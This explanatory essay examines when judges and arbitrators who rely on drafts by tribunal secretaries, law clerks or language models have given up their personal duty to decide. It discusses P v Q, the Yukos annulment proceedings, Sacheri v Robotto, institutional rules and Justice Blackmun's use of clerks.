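# When Relying on an Assistant's Draft Becomes Giving Up the Decision: Lessons from Tribunal Secretaries and Law Clerks for AI

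## What must a decision-maker do personally, and what do assistants do?

In March 2016 the chairman of a private tribunal hearing a commercial dispute meant to ask the tribunal's secretary, a lawyer with no vote in the case, for "Your reaction to this latest" from one side. The email went to that side's lawyers by mistake. That side later asked the English High Court to remove the two other arbitrators, arguing that they had left their work to the secretary. The judge, Popplewell (2017), refused in *P v Q and Ors*.

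Judges, arbitrators and officials commonly sign reasons that someone else drafted. Most legal systems permit this, though most forbid the assistant to decide the case. But research, summaries and drafts all influence a decision, so an outsider, and sometimes even the decision-maker, may find it hard to tell whether the assistant only helped or made part of the decision.

Arbitration settles disputes outside the courts. The parties agree, usually in a clause of the contract that they later dispute, that one arbitrator or a panel of three will hear the case and issue a binding decision, called an award. In *P v Q* the clause called for three arbitrators under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), one of several private institutions that administer such cases. A court will not normally hear the merits again, but it can annul the award ("set aside" or, in the United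 States, "vacate" it) for a short list of serious defects. In many countries one of those defects is that the arbitrators did not do the job the parties gave them, so a party that has lost on the merits has good reason to look into how the award was written.

A tribunal secretary assists the arbitrators and has no vote. The secretary in *P v Q* was a qualified lawyer who had worked at a large American firm before becoming the chairman's legal adviser. The closest equivalent in a court is the law clerk, usually a junior lawyer, who works for a judge and often drafts opinions.

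The legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* holds that a person may not pass on power delegated to them. Gary Born's treatise *International Commercial Arbitration* (2014) is the standard statement of the rule in arbitration. It says an arbitrator cannot delegate deciding the case, attending hearings and deliberations, or evaluating the parties' submissions and evidence. Popplewell, who quoted the passage, took Born to mean that an arbitrator may not transfer the function of evaluating but may have help with the work that goes into it: "Process and function are not the same." Read literally, the duty to evaluate would stop a secretary from doing much more than typing.

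### Why the duty is personal

Arbitration lawyers usually start from the fact that the parties chose a particular arbitrator. The choice is *intuitu personae*, "because of the person", and MoloLamken's *What is a tribunal secretary, and what do they do?* argues that because the choice is personal, the arbitrator should perform all the duties personally. *Administrative secretaries under the ICC Rules of Arbitration*, from In Principle, likewise links the arbitrator's obligation to hear and decide personally to the trust on which the role rests.

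Trust can also support a more relaxed view of delegation. Wolters Kluwer's *The Problem of Padawan* (2021) argues that parties who appoint an arbitrator trust that person's integrity, that how much work the arbitrator then gives a secretary is a technicality, and that the arbitrator is at fault if the trust proves misplaced. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Miss Moneypenny vs the Fourth Musketeer* (2013) comes close to this position, arguing that parties expect good judgment from an arbitrator, including about which tasks to delegate. Both arguments have some merit, but the parties never see the arbitrator decide what to delegate, and they learn of it, if at all, from a time sheet or a stray email.

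Litigants do not choose their judge, nor do applicants choose the official who handles their claim, so in courts and government offices the duty to decide personally rests on the appointment. The law gives a power to the holder of an office and subjects that person to controls, such as a selection process, an oath, rules on conflicts of interest and some means of removal. If a clerk settles the case, those controls apply to someone who did not decide it. Arbitral institutions partly address this problem by holding secretaries to the same standard of independence as arbitrators. The Wolters Kluwer article argues that the equal standard makes sense only for a "fourth arbitrator", meaning a secretary who has in effect joined the tribunal. That seems to underrate the influence a secretary can have without a vote. A secretary with ties to one party could, for example, slant a chronology in that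 party's favour.

The losing side also has a claim to the reasons on which the person with authority actually decided. Suppose an arbitrator finds for the claimant on a hunch and asks the secretary to write reasons that will withstand challenge. Even if the award is well argued, the respondent has not learned why it lost, and the arbitrator has not found out whether the hunch would hold up if they tried to justify it in writing. Popplewell called adjudication "often an iterative process", and for many people writing is part of that process. This is a good argument for decision-makers to do some of their own drafting. It does not prove that they must, since someone who checks a draft against the evidence and rewrites whatever is unsupported is also testing the conclusion.

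### The ladder of tasks

Assistants' tasks can be ranked by how close they come to making the decision. Administrative work, such as organising papers, booking rooms and sending letters, is at the bottom. Research comes next, followed by summaries and chronologies, then drafting reasons, then advising on the merits, where the assistant tells the decision-maker who ought to win. Deciding the case is at the top.

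Drafting ranks below advice even though it produces far more text. In an example from the Wolters Kluwer article, an arbitrator tells the secretary what the tribunal has resolved and asks for a draft of the operative part, the lines that order one party to pay the other. The secretary then writes the most consequential words in the award without deciding any of it. A one-line "reaction" to a party's letter involves almost no drafting but could carry a good deal of influence. (The chairman in *P v Q* explained that he had only wanted to know the status of some outstanding issues, and Popplewell saw no reason to doubt him.) Even the lower-ranked tasks carry some influence, because whoever writes a summary chooses what to leave out.

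The best-known attempt to write down the ladder of tasks is the 2014 *Young ICCA Guide on Arbitral Secretaries*, produced by a task force of younger practitioners under the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA). ICCA acknowledges that some people find secretaries' work beyond pure administration controversial. The table lists the tasks in Article 3 of the Guide alongside the results of two surveys the task force used, all as Popplewell quoted them. The 2012 survey went to a cross-section of arbitration practitioners, users and providers, and the 2013 survey went to about 100 practitioners.

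| Rung | Tasks in Article 3 of the Guide | Respondents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and administration | Administrative matters where no institution handles them; communicating with the institution and the parties; organising meetings and hearings; handling correspondence, submissions and evidence | No separate figure (95.0% supported the use of secretaries at all, 2012) |
| Research | Questions of law; discrete questions about factual evidence and witness testimony | 68.8% for legal research (2012) |
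| Procedural drafting | Procedural orders and similar documents | 60.2% (2012) |
| Summary and chronology | Reviewing submissions and evidence; drafting chronologies and summarising memoranda | 38.7% for analysing submissions (2012) |
| Drafting the award | "Appropriate parts of the award" | 45.2% for parts of the award (2012) |
| Deliberations | Attending them | 16.5% for taking part in them (2013) |
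| Advice on the merits | Not on the list | No figure |
| Deciding | Ruled out by Article 1(4), which bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their personal mandate | No figure |

Support falls as the tasks approach the decision, with one exception. More respondents accepted a secretary who drafts parts of the award than one who analyses the parties' submissions. They may have worried more about influence than about authorship, or they may have pictured the secretary drafting the routine parts. The wording of the question matters. *Ethical implications of using paralegals and tribunal secretaries* reports another 2012 survey, by Queen Mary School of International Arbitration and the law firm White & Case, in which 72% thought secretaries should be allowed to draft procedural orders and "non-substantive parts" of awards, and 70% said that secretaries had already done so.

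The Guide is more permissive than the people surveyed. It lists drafting parts of awards as a task for secretaries, although fewer than half of respondents favoured this. It also lists attending deliberations, which is less than the participation that 83.5% had rejected. The task force's members had between them served as secretaries in more than 90 arbitrations, so they knew the work and had some stake in it. They argued that a secretary confined to administration saves the tribunal little time. They relied on close supervision to protect the arbitrators' personal mandate, which is their duty to decide the case themselves, and left the tribunal to judge which parts of an award were "appropriate" for a secretary to draft, subject to the parties' preferences.

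### What the institutions allow

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) added an article on tribunal secretaries to its *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 1 June. Under Article 44, a tribunal may appoint a secretary to work under its direction and control, "without delegating its decision-making authority". The secretary must meet the same requirements of independence, impartiality and confidentiality as an arbitrator. The tribunal is required only to consult the parties before the appointment, although Pinsent Masons' *How the ICC's 2026 rules formalise tribunal secretary role* states that they can veto it. Writing as president of the ICC body that administers the cases, Salomon (2026) described the article in *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* as incorporating current practice.

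A guidance note that the ICC (2026) issued on the same day gives the details. Its list of "organisational and administrative tasks" is broader than that label suggests. It includes sending letters, doing legal research, attending deliberations and drafting the factual portions of an award (the history of the proceedings, the chronology and the summary of each party's position). It does not include legal reasoning. The tribunal must review whatever the secretary drafts, and no memorandum releases it from its duty to review the file personally "and/or draft itself" any decision. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether an arbitrator has to write anything.

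The LCIA used to set out the kinds of task a tribunal secretary could do, but now requires the parties to agree to them. Its 2015 guidance limited secretaries to matters such as organising papers, highlighting legal authorities and keeping chronologies. Gowling WLG's *LCIA Updates Guidance On Use Of Tribunal Secretaries* (2017) records that after *P v Q* the LCIA issued new guidance, which let a tribunal propose a wider role, up to writing first drafts of awards. The current LCIA rules (2020) contain no list of tasks, but a tribunal may "under no circumstances" delegate its decision-making function, and all parties must agree to both the person and the tasks before the secretary starts. Any extra task needs fresh agreement. However, a party that does not object within a reasonable time counts as having agreed, and few parties will want to begin a case by refusing a request from the people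 who will decide it. The rules are under review, and Charles Russell Speechlys' *LCIA Announces Consultation on Revising Arbitration Rules* (2026) gives 11 May 2026 as the closing date for comments.

The guidelines of the ICDR, the international division of the American Arbitration Association, resemble the ICC's note. Secretaries have no decision-making authority. They may draft factual and procedural histories, summaries of the parties' positions, and procedural orders, and may sit in on deliberations if the tribunal invites them. The rules of CEPANI, Belgium's arbitration centre, were stricter as of 2021, when the Wolters Kluwer article said they barred secretaries from deliberations and from drafting the award.

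The ICC, the LCIA and the ICDR all forbid handing over the decision, but they differ on who sets the limits of the help. The ICC and the ICDR name the tasks themselves, while the LCIA lets the parties agree to have a secretary draft the reasoning itself. They also differ on pay. An ICC tribunal must pay its secretary without adding to the parties' costs, while the LCIA lets the parties agree an hourly rate that becomes part of the costs of the case. The ICC's approach spares the parties a second bill, but ICC fees depend on the sum in dispute, not on hours worked, so an arbitrator may still gain financially by passing work to a cheaper junior.

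### Delegation, adoption, rubber-stamping and abdication

Delegation means giving a task to someone else while keeping the decision and the responsibility for it. An arbitrator who asks for a chronology is delegating in this sense, which is harmless, although institutions often use "delegate" for what they forbid. Adoption means taking another person's text as one's own reasons after checking it and agreeing with it. The claimant in *P v Q* used the word critically, complaining that the two arbitrators had adopted the decisions rather than made them. The arbitrators replied that "being of one mind with the Chairman" was not rubber-stamping. Someone who has read the submissions, formed a view and then found it well expressed in another person's draft has little reason to write it out again.

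Rubber-stamping is approving a draft without examining it. Abdication is letting someone or something else settle the matter, so that the appointed person only signs. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. An arbitrator who approves the procedural history without reading it has rubber-stamped that part of the award but may still have decided the case. A judge who studies every page of a clerk's draft and thinks it wrong, but signs it because the clerk is cleverer, has abdicated without rubber-stamping. That judge failed to exercise independent judgment, which means making up one's own mind on the parties' arguments and evidence, whatever advice one has received.

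A language model, an AI system that produces text in response to written instructions, can sort a case file, find authorities, summarise the submissions, build a chronology, draft a procedural order or a full set of reasons, recommend an outcome and, if asked, produce a verdict. But the parties or the law gave the office of decision-maker to someone else, and a model cannot sign the declaration of independence that the ICC and the LCIA require even of a secretary. Linklaters' *Helping to shape the next generation of the LCIA rules* cites the experience with secretaries in urging the LCIA to restate that tribunals must not give up their decision-making. The ICC's 2026 rules have no express provision on AI, as Charles Russell Speechlys point out. A model also makes it easy to hand over several tasks at once. A tribunal can ask its secretary for a chronology and get only that, but a judge who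 gives a model the case file and asks for draft reasons before settling the result gets the research, the selection of facts and a view of the merits in a single document, because the draft has to favour one side.

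## What did courts decide when arbitrators were accused of letting a secretary decide?

The institutions' ban on handing over the decision helps a losing party only if a court will enforce the ban. English and Dutch courts have rejected detailed accusations that arbitrators let a secretary decide, including in a case over awards worth $50 billion. In doing so, they had to define what an arbitrator must do personally.

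### Three procedural decisions in *P v Q*

P, the party that received the misdirected email in *P v Q*, objected to three procedural decisions when the tribunal had not yet made an award. The tribunal had made these decisions while P was also involved in a second arbitration over the same rights. Popplewell considered each decision, because how much attention an arbitrator owes a decision depends on what kind it is.

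The record-sharing decision of 2015 dealt with whether papers from the LCIA case could go to the parties in the other case. The two sides had agreed on nearly everything before the tribunal ruled, and the tribunal postponed the remaining dispute, about witness statements given in confidence. In July 2015 the tribunal refused to suspend the LCIA case to let the other tribunal hear its case first. It had already refused a suspension seven months earlier, in a 17-page decision that P did not criticise.

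The longest of the three, in February 2016, ran to more than 60 pages. Q, the opposing party, had complained that P was making no genuine effort to obtain documents from third parties, despite an earlier order to do so. The tribunal did not rule on whether P had broken the order, but it made P's lawyers certify the steps they had taken. P then disclosed about 10,000 more documents, which Popplewell inferred it should have produced the first time.

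P went first to the LCIA, as English law required, and asked it to remove all three arbitrators. P complained that the tribunal had given the secretary work beyond what the LCIA permitted, that the chairman had sought the secretary's views on substantial procedural issues, and that the two other arbitrators had taken too little part. The LCIA appointed three experienced arbitrators to rule on the challenge, and they rejected all these complaints. They did remove the chairman, but because his remarks at a conference cast doubt on his impartiality.

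P then asked the High Court to remove the other two arbitrators. Under section 24 of the Arbitration Act 1996, a court may do so if an arbitrator has failed to conduct the proceedings properly and the failure has caused, or will cause, substantial injustice. P mainly alleged that the two had "effectively passed their pens to the Tribunal Secretary" by approving drafts that reached them fully formed. As the case went on, P added fallback arguments that the two were responsible for anything the chairman had improperly delegated to the secretary, should have supervised the chairman, should not have left him to decide the secretary's duties, and had misdescribed the extent of the delegation in their letters. Popplewell took the shifting grounds as a sign of a weak case.

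On the main allegation, Popplewell accepted the arbitrators' account of how they had worked, which P did not call dishonest. They had read the parties' submissions and formed a preliminary view. The chairman, with the secretary's help, had then sent them a draft, which they could amend or approve. Popplewell found nothing wrong with making procedural decisions this way, and the LCIA rules would have allowed them to leave those decisions to the chairman altogether. The only evidence against their account came from time sheets, and he thought the recorded hours were enough for the work they described.

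In answer to the fallback arguments, the judge in *P v Q* held that an arbitrator who asks a colleague for a draft has not delegated any of the decision, and that arbitrators can be removed under the statute only for their own failings. They need not supervise an experienced chairman unless something alerts them to a problem. So in England a co-arbitrator may approve a procedural draft without knowing who wrote it. The two co-arbitrators in that case said that they had treated each draft as the chairman's, "regardless of whatever assistance he may have received". This leaves only the chairman responsible for noticing if the secretary is steering the result, although co-arbitrators who have read the submissions themselves have a fair chance of noticing that a draft is wrong.

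### Independent judgment as the English test

Popplewell defined the test by what the arbitrator does and did not list tasks forbidden to the secretary. No arbitrator may use a secretary in a way that gives up or weakens the arbitrator's own "personal decision-making function". Each arbitrator must reach an independent judgment after considering both sides' submissions, and must be reasonably diligent in doing so. How much work this takes depends on the decision and the circumstances.

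Because this test distinguishes process from function, an arbitrator may listen to other people's opinions. A judge can hear a law clerk's view and then reach an independent one, and Popplewell saw no reason why an arbitrator could not do the same.

Popplewell nevertheless wrote that the safest course is to give the secretary no task that involves expressing a view on the merits of an issue. Otherwise, he warned, there may be a real danger that the secretary influences the tribunal inappropriately. He thought this danger existed for every tribunal, but might be greater for arbitrators with no judicial background. Many practitioners fear that secretaries will become "fourth arbitrators", and he called that fear understandable.

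P could not use this advice as a ground for removal, because section 24 requires an actual failure and best practice is meant to reduce the risk of one. Asking for a secretary's opinion does not in itself show that the arbitrator stopped deciding. Even if the chairman's email had asked for the secretary's view of P's letter, Popplewell would not have inferred that the chairman had given up any part of the decision. He added that this was especially so because the chairman was an experienced judge, used to reaching his own conclusions with junior lawyers around him. He cited no evidence for this psychological claim, and long experience might also make a judge more comfortable relying on a trusted junior.

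P would have lost even if it had proved improper delegation, because it could not show substantial injustice. Under English law, the applicant must show that the tribunal might have decided differently without the failure. P did not try to show this, and said instead that it had lost all trust in the two arbitrators. Popplewell followed an earlier ruling that lost confidence does not amount to substantial injustice without some concrete prejudice. After the chairman's removal, the reconstituted tribunal had also reviewed the three decisions without the secretary and let them stand.

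The requirement to show substantial injustice fits poorly with a duty that is supposed to be personal. If parties are entitled to the judgment of the people they appointed, they lose something when someone else decides, even if the result is the same. English law in effect accepts that loss to prevent complaints that would change nothing from disrupting arbitrations. That choice is defensible, but it means a party can learn little about who actually decided from a finding of "no substantial injustice".

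*P v Q* is also a limited precedent for final awards, because Popplewell tied the effort required of each arbitrator to the nature of the decision. A six-page order recording what the parties have mostly agreed requires less effort than a ruling on whether someone committed fraud. Popplewell did cite a decision of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, 4A_709/2014 of 21 May 2015, that went further in one respect. The court held that a secretary may give some help with drafting the award itself, if the tribunal supervises the work and the secretary follows its instructions.

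Three years before *P v Q*, another English judge, Flaux, heard a similar accusation in *Sonatrach v Statoil* (2014). The arbitrators expressly denied it, and Popplewell recounts that Flaux thought their denial should have ended the matter. According to Puertas and Álvarez in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal’s Secretaries*, the application to set aside the award failed because the applicant had not established that the secretary took part in the deliberations, and the court could not infer it. An English court will therefore be inclined to believe arbitrators who give a coherent account of their own work.

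### *Yukos*: can arbitrators adopt reasoning that an assistant wrote?

*Yukos* was a harder case because it concerned final awards and the losing party alleged that an assistant had written much of the reasoning on the central issues.

Three former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos began arbitration against Russia in 2004 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in the energy sector. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021), the tribunal found that Russia had used tax measures to bankrupt Yukos so that it could acquire the company's assets and eliminate its chairman, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, as a political rival. In July 2014, the three arbitrators signed awards totalling just over $50 billion. The tribunal also had two administrative secretaries and an assistant, the lawyer Martin Valasek, whom it had introduced to the parties as a contact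 person.

The District Court of The Hague annulled the awards in 2016 because it found that Russia had never validly agreed to arbitrate. It therefore did not have to consider the complaint about Valasek, as Bird & Bird's *Yukos the saga continues* points out. The Court of Appeal of The Hague reversed that ruling on 18 February 2020 and had to consider the complaint. According to the Dutch text of its judgment on italaw, Russia argued that the arbitrators had breached their mandate by leaving substantive work to Valasek. Russia also argued that he had become a fourth arbitrator, so the tribunal was wrongly composed, since Dutch law requires an odd number of arbitrators. As evidence, it relied on hours billed and on linguists who attributed much of the text to him.

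The court doubted the linguists' method but did not base its decision on those doubts. It assumed for the sake of argument that Valasek had contributed heavily to the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and damages by supplying text that the arbitrators used in whole or in part, and it still refused to set the awards aside. The assumption put Russia at a disadvantage, because the Court of Appeal then saw no need to hear Valasek or the linguists on who had written what. Russia also wanted to question Valasek about his alleged role in the decision-making, but the court held that Russia had not supported that allegation with enough facts.

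The court distinguished writing a text from making the decision it records. In Puertas and Álvarez's translation, the court said the linguists could identify a text's probable author, but not whether he wrote it "on his own authority or on the instructions" of someone else. Nothing in the linguists' reports showed that Valasek had told the arbitrators which side was right. Russia also had not shown that his drafts influenced the arbitrators, because it had not established that they made their decisions after receiving the drafts.

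Russia argued that even if an assistant could write memoranda summarising the facts and the law, the arbitrators had to write the decisive parts of the award themselves. The Court of Appeal did not think the line between the two was always clear. Large parts of the awards summarised the parties' arguments, and a passage in them could have been based on a perfectly proper memorandum. The court accepted that an assistant's text might be slanted or incomplete, but it regarded checking for this as the arbitrators' job.

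The court relied on the arbitrators' choice to "assume responsibility" for Valasek's drafts, in the translation that Puertas and Álvarez quote. They could use the drafts in whole or in part, with or without amendments. Adopting the drafts was therefore enough, but the court did not find that the arbitrators had checked every passage. It held that checking was their responsibility and noted that Russia had not accused them of adopting the drafts blindly. A party that alleged blind copying and could support the allegation would have a different case.

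The argument that Valasek had acted as a fourth arbitrator failed on formal grounds. The awards named three arbitrators, all three had signed, and Valasek's drafting did not change who sat on the tribunal.

### How serious a breach has to be

The Court of Appeal said that drafting parts of the awards was undeniably substantive work. But the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) arbitration rules, which governed the case, did not address whether an assistant could do it, and the court found no unwritten rule against it. The court concluded that, unless the parties have made a specific agreement on the matter, arbitrators may decide how much drafting to give an assistant, provided that they take the substantive decisions themselves, without influence from third parties.

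A breach of the mandate leads to annulment only if it is serious. The Court of Appeal held that, in a case like this one, a breach would be serious only if the arbitrators had delegated the substantive decisions to Valasek or given him final responsibility for some part of the awards. It did not say how large that part would have to be.

The tribunal had also failed to tell the parties fully what Valasek was doing. Puertas and Álvarez report that the court accepted this criticism but ruled that, in the circumstances, the omission was not serious enough to annul the award. The point was central for Russia, which argued that parties could consent to an assistant's substantive work only if they knew about it. Under the ruling, a tribunal still has a duty to inform the parties, but that duty has little force after the award is issued, because the parties can no longer object to the assistant's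 tasks or ask the tribunal to limit them.

The court's reasoning is weakest on the order of events. The court treated it as possible that the arbitrators had made their decisions first and that Valasek then put them into words. That is plausible for the main conclusions. But the paragraph numbers in the final awards run past 1,800, and the awards contain many smaller judgments about which evidence to believe and how to calculate the damages. It is hard to imagine the three arbitrators settling all of these before anyone started drafting. If Popplewell is right that adjudication is often iterative, arbitrators make some decisions during drafting, and whoever supplies the text may influence them. The English test allows such influence so long as the arbitrator exercises independent judgment. The Dutch wording, "without influence from third parties", is stricter, but the court required Russia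 to prove the influence.

Russia took the complaint to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, arguing that Valasek, the tribunal's assistant, had done substantive work and that the tribunal had not been open about it. Advocate General P. Vlas, who gave the court independent advice, recommended dismissing Russia's whole appeal. On 5 November 2021, the Supreme Court rejected the complaint about Valasek without giving reasons, which Dutch law allows when a complaint cannot succeed and answering it would not matter for the unity or development of the law. The Court of Appeal's ruling on Valasek therefore stands, but the Supreme Court did not adopt its test as a general one. The Court of Appeal itself had said it was not deciding how tribunals and assistants should divide their work in general.

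The Supreme Court of the Netherlands did explain how it assesses the seriousness of a breach when it ruled on a different complaint. The treaty required the arbitrators to refer a question about Russia's taxes to the competent tax authorities, and they had not done so. The court let the awards stand because the arbitrators could have disregarded the authorities' conclusions and the Court of Appeal could reasonably find that the answer would not have changed the result. English law similarly requires substantial injustice, so in both countries breaking a procedural duty is not enough to overturn an award if the breach probably made no difference.

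The same judgment quashed the Court of Appeal's rulings on another point. Russia had accused the shareholders of fraud during the arbitration, and the Court of Appeal had wrongly refused to consider the accusation in these proceedings. In its summary, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*, the Supreme Court said the case would go to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, but the Hague ruling on the tribunal's mandate was now final.

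The Amsterdam court rejected the remaining ground in 2024. *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (Practical Law, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court then rejected Russia's last appeal. The Supreme Court called its October 2025 decision "a definitive end" to the dispute, AP (2025) reported. The shareholders still have to collect the money abroad. In February 2025, the Court of Appeal in England upheld a ruling that Russia could not argue again there that it had never agreed to arbitrate, according to the UK Supreme Court (2025).

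### A challenge based on what the arbitrators could understand

Arbitration lawyers usually cite *Sacheri v Robotto*, a 1989 ruling of Italy's Supreme Court, as the rare case in which a challenge of this kind succeeded. Quimbee's *Sacheri (Italy) v. Robotto (Italy)* summarises the facts. Two parties to a construction contract had agreed to formal arbitration, which in Italy meant the arbitrators had to decide according to law. The arbitrators knew about construction but had no legal training. They appointed a lawyer as an expert to write the award, which went in Robotto's favour.

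Sacheri argued that the lawyer had done much more than write up the award. According to Sacheri, the arbitrators knew so little law that they could neither understand nor review the text, and so they had given up the powers they received on appointment. The court of appeal in Genoa found the award valid, and Sacheri appealed to the Supreme Court.

Specialists in a trade often sit as arbitrators, and the English and Dutch reasoning would not stop them from taking legal advice. The difficulty arises when they cannot evaluate that advice. The co-arbitrators in *P v Q* could compare the chairman's draft with their own reading of the submissions, and the arbitrators in *Yukos* could check what Valasek gave them, whether or not they did so thoroughly. On Sacheri's account, the construction experts could not tell whether the lawyer was right. Their signatures could show that they accepted the result,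 but not that they had judged the legal issues independently.

Sacheri also had an advantage over P and Russia, because a court can establish from public facts that an arbitrator has no legal training and that the case depended on questions of law, without knowing what was said in private. A complaint that an arbitrator was unable to check a draft may therefore be easier to prove than a complaint that the arbitrator did not check it.

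### The tests side by side

The courts asked who decided, who checked the text, who took responsibility for it and what the parties had agreed. For *Sacheri*, the table gives the facts and Sacheri's argument.

| | *P v Q* (England, 2017) | *Yukos* (Court of Appeal of The Hague, 2020) | *Sacheri v Robotto* (Italy, 1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Each arbitrator must exercise independent judgment, but may hear the secretary's views | The arbitrators must take the substantive decisions; drafting the reasons does not amount to taking them | Arbitrators without legal training appointed a lawyer, who formulated the award |
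| Who checked? | The chairman edited the secretary's drafts; the co-arbitrators read the submissions and reviewed the chairman's drafts | Checking was the arbitrators' job; Russia did not allege that they had copied blindly | According to Sacheri, nobody on the tribunal was able to |
| Who took responsibility? | The chairman adopted the drafts as his own, and all three arbitrators agreed to the decisions | The three arbitrators, who signed the awards and accepted the drafts as theirs | According to Sacheri, the arbitrators had given up their powers to the lawyer |
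| What had the parties agreed? | To the secretary and his identity, with no limits on his tasks | Nothing specific about drafting; the tribunal had introduced the assistant as a contact person | Formal arbitration, with a decision based on law |

Who made the decision matters most, but courts cannot observe an arbitrator deciding. This is partly why they look at other evidence, such as whether the arbitrator checked the draft and took responsibility for it. Taking responsibility is the weakest evidence, because an arbitrator who abdicates will usually sign the award too. Checking is better evidence, but only if it could have led to a different answer. An arbitrator who only corrects the spelling in a draft on liability has still left the decision to the person who wrote it.

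An agreement between the parties can change what counts as improper delegation. Popplewell said that a secretary's analysis of submissions was not improper delegation "absent contrary agreement by the parties", and the Dutch court made a similar reservation. Neither had to decide what happens when a secretary exceeds an agreed limit. With such a limit, the complaining party would at least not have to prove what was in the arbitrators' minds.

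### Can a losing party ever meet the threshold?

Puertas and Álvarez think the Hague decision was sound but concede that some readers may see it as demanding evidence that the challenging party "can hardly" obtain. The people accused hold almost all of that evidence. Russia had asked for a rough description of Valasek's work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, refused, saying that deliberations are confidential, and the Court of Appeal declined to infer from this refusal that Valasek had taken part in them. The English approach creates a similar problem. A court that starts from the arbitrators' own denial needs solid evidence against it, and an outsider seldom has anything beyond time sheets.

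Puertas and Álvarez call Russia's complaint the "holding the pen" argument, a label they take from Rainey and Sharma (2020), in *In search of certainty*. After *Yukos*, proof that a secretary drafted even important parts of an award may not be enough for a challenge to succeed. Puertas and Álvarez contrast this with Polkinghorne and Rosenberg's earlier proposal to bar secretaries from drafting any substantive portion. Puertas and Álvarez read the ruling as allowing such drafting if the arbitrators give guidance beforehand and scrutinise the result. This is a sensible rule for tribunals, but it is stricter than the one the court enforced, since Russia would have lost even without proof that the arbitrators gave guidance.

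The main reply to the criticism is that awards should be final, since parties choose arbitration partly to end their dispute. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that courts must not let an application for annulment become a disguised appeal. It based this restraint on the public interest in effective arbitration, and confined intervention to clear cases. A party ordered to pay $50 billion will look for any defect in the award. If a secretary's authorship were enough to annul an award, many would be open to attack, including those in which the arbitrators had thought through every issue. Even without such a rule, the Dutch proceedings in *Yukos* lasted more than a decade. A high threshold is also somewhat fair because the accusation is grave. Popplewell insisted that a party should make it only after careful thought and in precise terms.

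Dutch courts show less restraint about whether the parties validly agreed to arbitrate, which they examine for themselves. Rainey and Sharma observe that in *Yukos* the Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction on a ground the shareholders had not raised before the arbitrators or in the District Court. A complaint about delegation arguably deserves equally close scrutiny, because parties who agree to arbitrate before three named people have not agreed to a decision by a fourth. However, a court can settle whether an agreement exists largely from documents and legal argument, whereas a full inquiry into who decided would mean questioning the arbitrators about their deliberations.

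Finality is a good reason not to annul awards on suspicion, but it does not justify keeping the parties ignorant of the assistant's role during the case, when disclosure puts no award at risk. Puertas and Álvarez want tribunals or institutions to give the parties a general description of what a secretary does, and they do not consider the secrecy of deliberations a compelling reason to refuse. In a 2006 report that Popplewell quotes, joint committees of the New York City Bar Association similarly argued that the best answer to the fear of undue influence was disclosure, transparency and the parties' informed consent. If the tribunal in *Yukos* had told the parties at the outset that its assistant would draft parts of the awards, Russia could have objected then or asked for a written limit on his role. With such a limit, proving that he wrote those parts would have proved a breach, and the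 parties would have argued about whether it was serious.

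## When has a judge's reliance on law clerks and staff lawyers gone too far?

Unlike the parties in *Yukos*, litigants in court cannot agree on a written limit to an assistant's role. Judges choose their own law clerks, decide what the clerks do and seldom disclose those arrangements outside their chambers. In the United States, clerks commonly write the first draft of the opinion, so a losing party gains little by showing that a clerk did so. American courts have intervened when clerks gathered evidence or made rulings while the judge was away. The most serious known case comes from Louisiana, where a staff lawyer disposed of prisoners' petitions for 13 years, apparently without any judge reading them.

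### From research help to first drafts

Horace Gray, a justice of the US Supreme Court, began hiring recent law graduates as assistants in 1882 and at first paid them himself. Congress later funded clerks for all the justices and then for judges in the lower federal courts. The early clerks mostly did research and secretarial work. After the Second World War, as caseloads grew and Congress paid for more clerks, more judges asked their clerks to draft opinions, and many judges went from writing opinions to editing them.

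Richard Posner, who sat on the federal appeals court in Chicago from 1981 to 2017, disliked this change. He wrote his own opinions and urged other judges to do the same, arguing that a line of reasoning can seem sound until its author tries to write it down. In *Colony Square Company v. Prudential Insurance Company of America*, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, criticised trial judges who let one of the parties draft their orders. It said that writing makes a judge "wrestle with the difficult issues". A judge who relies on a clerk's draft can skip that work too, although a clerk, unlike a party's lawyer, has no client to favour.

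Judge Wilson of the Eleventh Circuit ranked explaining decisions in written opinions as a judge's second most important responsibility (Wilson, 2003). His article, which is about how judges write those opinions, thanks his law clerk in its opening footnote. Accepting a clerk's help is consistent with that responsibility if the judge's duty is to give an explanation that the judge has tested and accepts, whoever drafted it.

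Robert McNichols, a federal trial judge in Washington State, defended the work of his chambers in 1992 after a litigant complained about one of the judge's law clerks, who had once represented the opposing party in a union grievance. *Law Clerks Gone Wild* (Potter, 2010) quotes his reply to the suggestion that the motion had not been decided by a properly appointed federal judge: "It was." McNichols described at length how his chambers worked and moved the case to another clerk, while insisting that the first had done nothing improper.

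McNichols asked readers to take his word for it, but there is a better argument for edited drafts. A judge with a heavy caseload can spend the time saved on the hard points, and may see faults more easily in someone else's prose. But a judge who tests every sentence of a draft can still miss an argument that the clerk left out, unless the judge has read the parties' briefs first. Posner's method gives some protection against this, since a judge who starts with a blank page has to go to the briefs for material.

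### The dispute over Justice Blackmun

In a 2005 article in the magazine *Legal Affairs*, the historian David Garrow accused Harry Blackmun, a Supreme Court justice from 1970 to 1994, of ceding far too much of his work to his clerks. Garrow relied on Blackmun's papers, which the Library of Congress had opened to researchers the year before. He argued that the clerks had drafted the opinions and advised Blackmun on how to vote, and that Blackmun gave his clerks more control than any other recent justice whose papers were open did theirs. Garrow called this an abdication of judicial responsibility.

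Blackmun's defenders can answer that a memo urging a particular vote shows only what the clerk wanted, and that the justice might have voted that way anyway. The justices also discuss and vote on cases in a private conference that clerks do not attend, so Blackmun had to state his position to eight colleagues on his own. Comparing him with other justices is unreliable because he kept an unusually full record. Another justice may have relied on clerks just as heavily and thrown the memos away.

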